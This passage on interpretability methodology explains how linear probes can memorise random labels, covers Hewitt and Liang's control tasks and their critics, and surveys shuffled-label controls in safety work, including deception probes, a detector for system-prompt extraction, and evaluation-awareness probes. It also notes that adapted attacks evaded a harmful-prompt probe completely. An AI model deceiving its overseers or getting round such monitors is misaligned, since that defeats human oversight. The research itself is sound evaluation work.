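Under Cover's result, suitable weights exist, but training may not choose them. Developers usually add an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used a penalty strength of 10 to reproduce a deception probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) chose among four strengths by cross-validation. *"Did you lie?"* (2026) searched over layers, probe types and probe settings, with at least 1,000 examples per label. A tester has to repeat any such search on the random labels.

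How much a penalty reduces memorisation depends on the activations. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally common and the activations are centred on zero, an extremely strong penalty makes the probe's weights point from the average activation for harmless prompts towards the average for harmful ones. Some developers use this difference in means directly as a probe.

Suppose each prompt's activations are 4,096 independent random numbers with variance 1, and the labels of the 3,000 training prompts are random. Each training prompt shifts its own score by about 4,096 towards its label. The other prompts add noise with a standard deviation of √(3,000 × 4,096), or about 3,500. The probe therefore reproduces about 88% of the random labels, even under the strongest possible penalty.

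Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the variation were in 100 equally important directions, the same calculation would give 57%, and 100% accuracy on the real labels would be strong evidence of a pattern. The tester can check which case applies by retraining the probe on random labels with the penalty in place.

Retraining a probe on saved activations takes little compute, and *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a way to avoid retraining for probes fitted by least squares with a fixed penalty. Such a probe's predictions equal a matrix multiplied by the list of labels, and the matrix depends only on the activations. The tester can compute the matrix once, then get the predictions for each new set of random labels with one multiplication. This shortcut does not work for logistic regression, which many safety probes use.

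### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, adapted the random-label idea to probes for grammar in a language model. The main task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence.

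A probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its randomly assigned tag. Each word keeps the same tag across sentences, so the probe can also use the memorised tags on new sentences that contain familiar words. Hewitt and Liang could therefore measure memorisation on held-out sentences. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

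The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised real accuracy by only 0.1 points but control accuracy by 21.6. Most of the added capacity was therefore unnecessary for the real task. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed real accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Training on fewer sentences also helped on this task, as did a suitable weight penalty, which was especially helpful on a second task about sentence structure. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes, did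 not reliably help.

A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, so a probe can do well there by relying on each word's usual tags.

Critics object that the control task differs too much from the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's tag, and a probe's score on it may be weak evidence of how the probe handles grammar.

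*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy reflects only the probe, arguing that the language model's representations can also help with a random task, for example by making words easy to identify. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look less selective than the alternatives, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe for needing many examples or a complicated rule. The paper reports that this measure does not need the careful tuning that selectivity does.

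Probes do overfit, however. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes with 1,024 hidden units to identify the answers to simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Of the 591 probes that fitted their training sets well, 426 failed almost completely on test examples.

### Shuffled labels in safety research

Safety researchers have started to use similar controls, but often in a form that does not measure memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but omits the rule that ties each label to a word. If every prompt gets its own random label, nothing a probe memorises can help it with a new prompt. Its held-out accuracy will be at chance however much it memorised, so the tester has to measure accuracy on the training prompts instead.

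In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a shuffled-label control for LeakGauge, which detects attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless message. After training on shuffled labels, LeakGauge had an AUROC of about 0.5 on test data. This is evidence that its normal results do not come from a leak between the training and test sets, but a detector that memorised every shuffled label would have scored the same. Memorisation is unlikely here because LeakGauge has fewer than 500 weights and was trained on 12,787 examples.

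*Confidently Deceptive* also compares a deception probe with a shuffled-label baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels but keeps the real test labels. It reports balanced accuracy, which handles class imbalance, but again scores only new examples, so it can't measure the probe's capacity to fit random labels. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions in the activations as a control for a probe that detects whether a model is being tested. That control can't measure capacity either, because it isn't fitted to labels.

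*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes closer to the original design. It studies activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning, and gives all activations at the same position the same random label. A probe can then do well on held-out examples only by recognising their positions. A safety researcher could similarly give all prompts built from the same attack template the same random label. A high score on new prompts from those templates would show that the probe can recognise individual templates.

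No published study seems to have used a randomised-label test to flag an overfitted safety classifier, though this is more certain for probes than for fine-tuned classifiers. To add the test, researchers who already train probes on shuffled labels would only need to report training accuracy as well.

### Real patterns that do not mean harm

A classifier can fail on new kinds of input without memorising many of its training labels. Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained a small detector on how predictable the last 20 tokens of a message were to the Llama 4 Scout model. The detector's AUROC was 0.983 on new messages built from familiar attack templates but only 0.557 on templates it had not seen. With about 350 weights, it could not have memorised many of its 12,787 training labels. More likely, it learned patterns common to the training templates but absent from the new ones.

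Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on whole datasets left out of training and found that the best threshold varied widely from one dataset to another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reported that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

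Scrambling labels is a poor way to detect a probe's reliance on surface cues, because those cues really are correlated with the labels in the training set. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that seemed to distinguish three kinds of reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy and a permutation p-value below 0.0002, but the format of the prompts explained the whole result. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer had an AUROC of 0.643 for separating harmful prompts from benign ones and 0.866 for separating two harmless collections of text, so it was mostly detecting topics.

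Sometimes the training data fits both the intended rule and another one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes trained on situations where the model is expected to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the answer the model has been told to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. Flipping labels affects both rules equally, so separating them requires examples in which the instructions call for a false answer.

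A further problem is that people trying to avoid detection search for inputs on which the classifier fails. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 ordinary harmful prompts, but none of 300 prompts that attackers had adapted to the defence.
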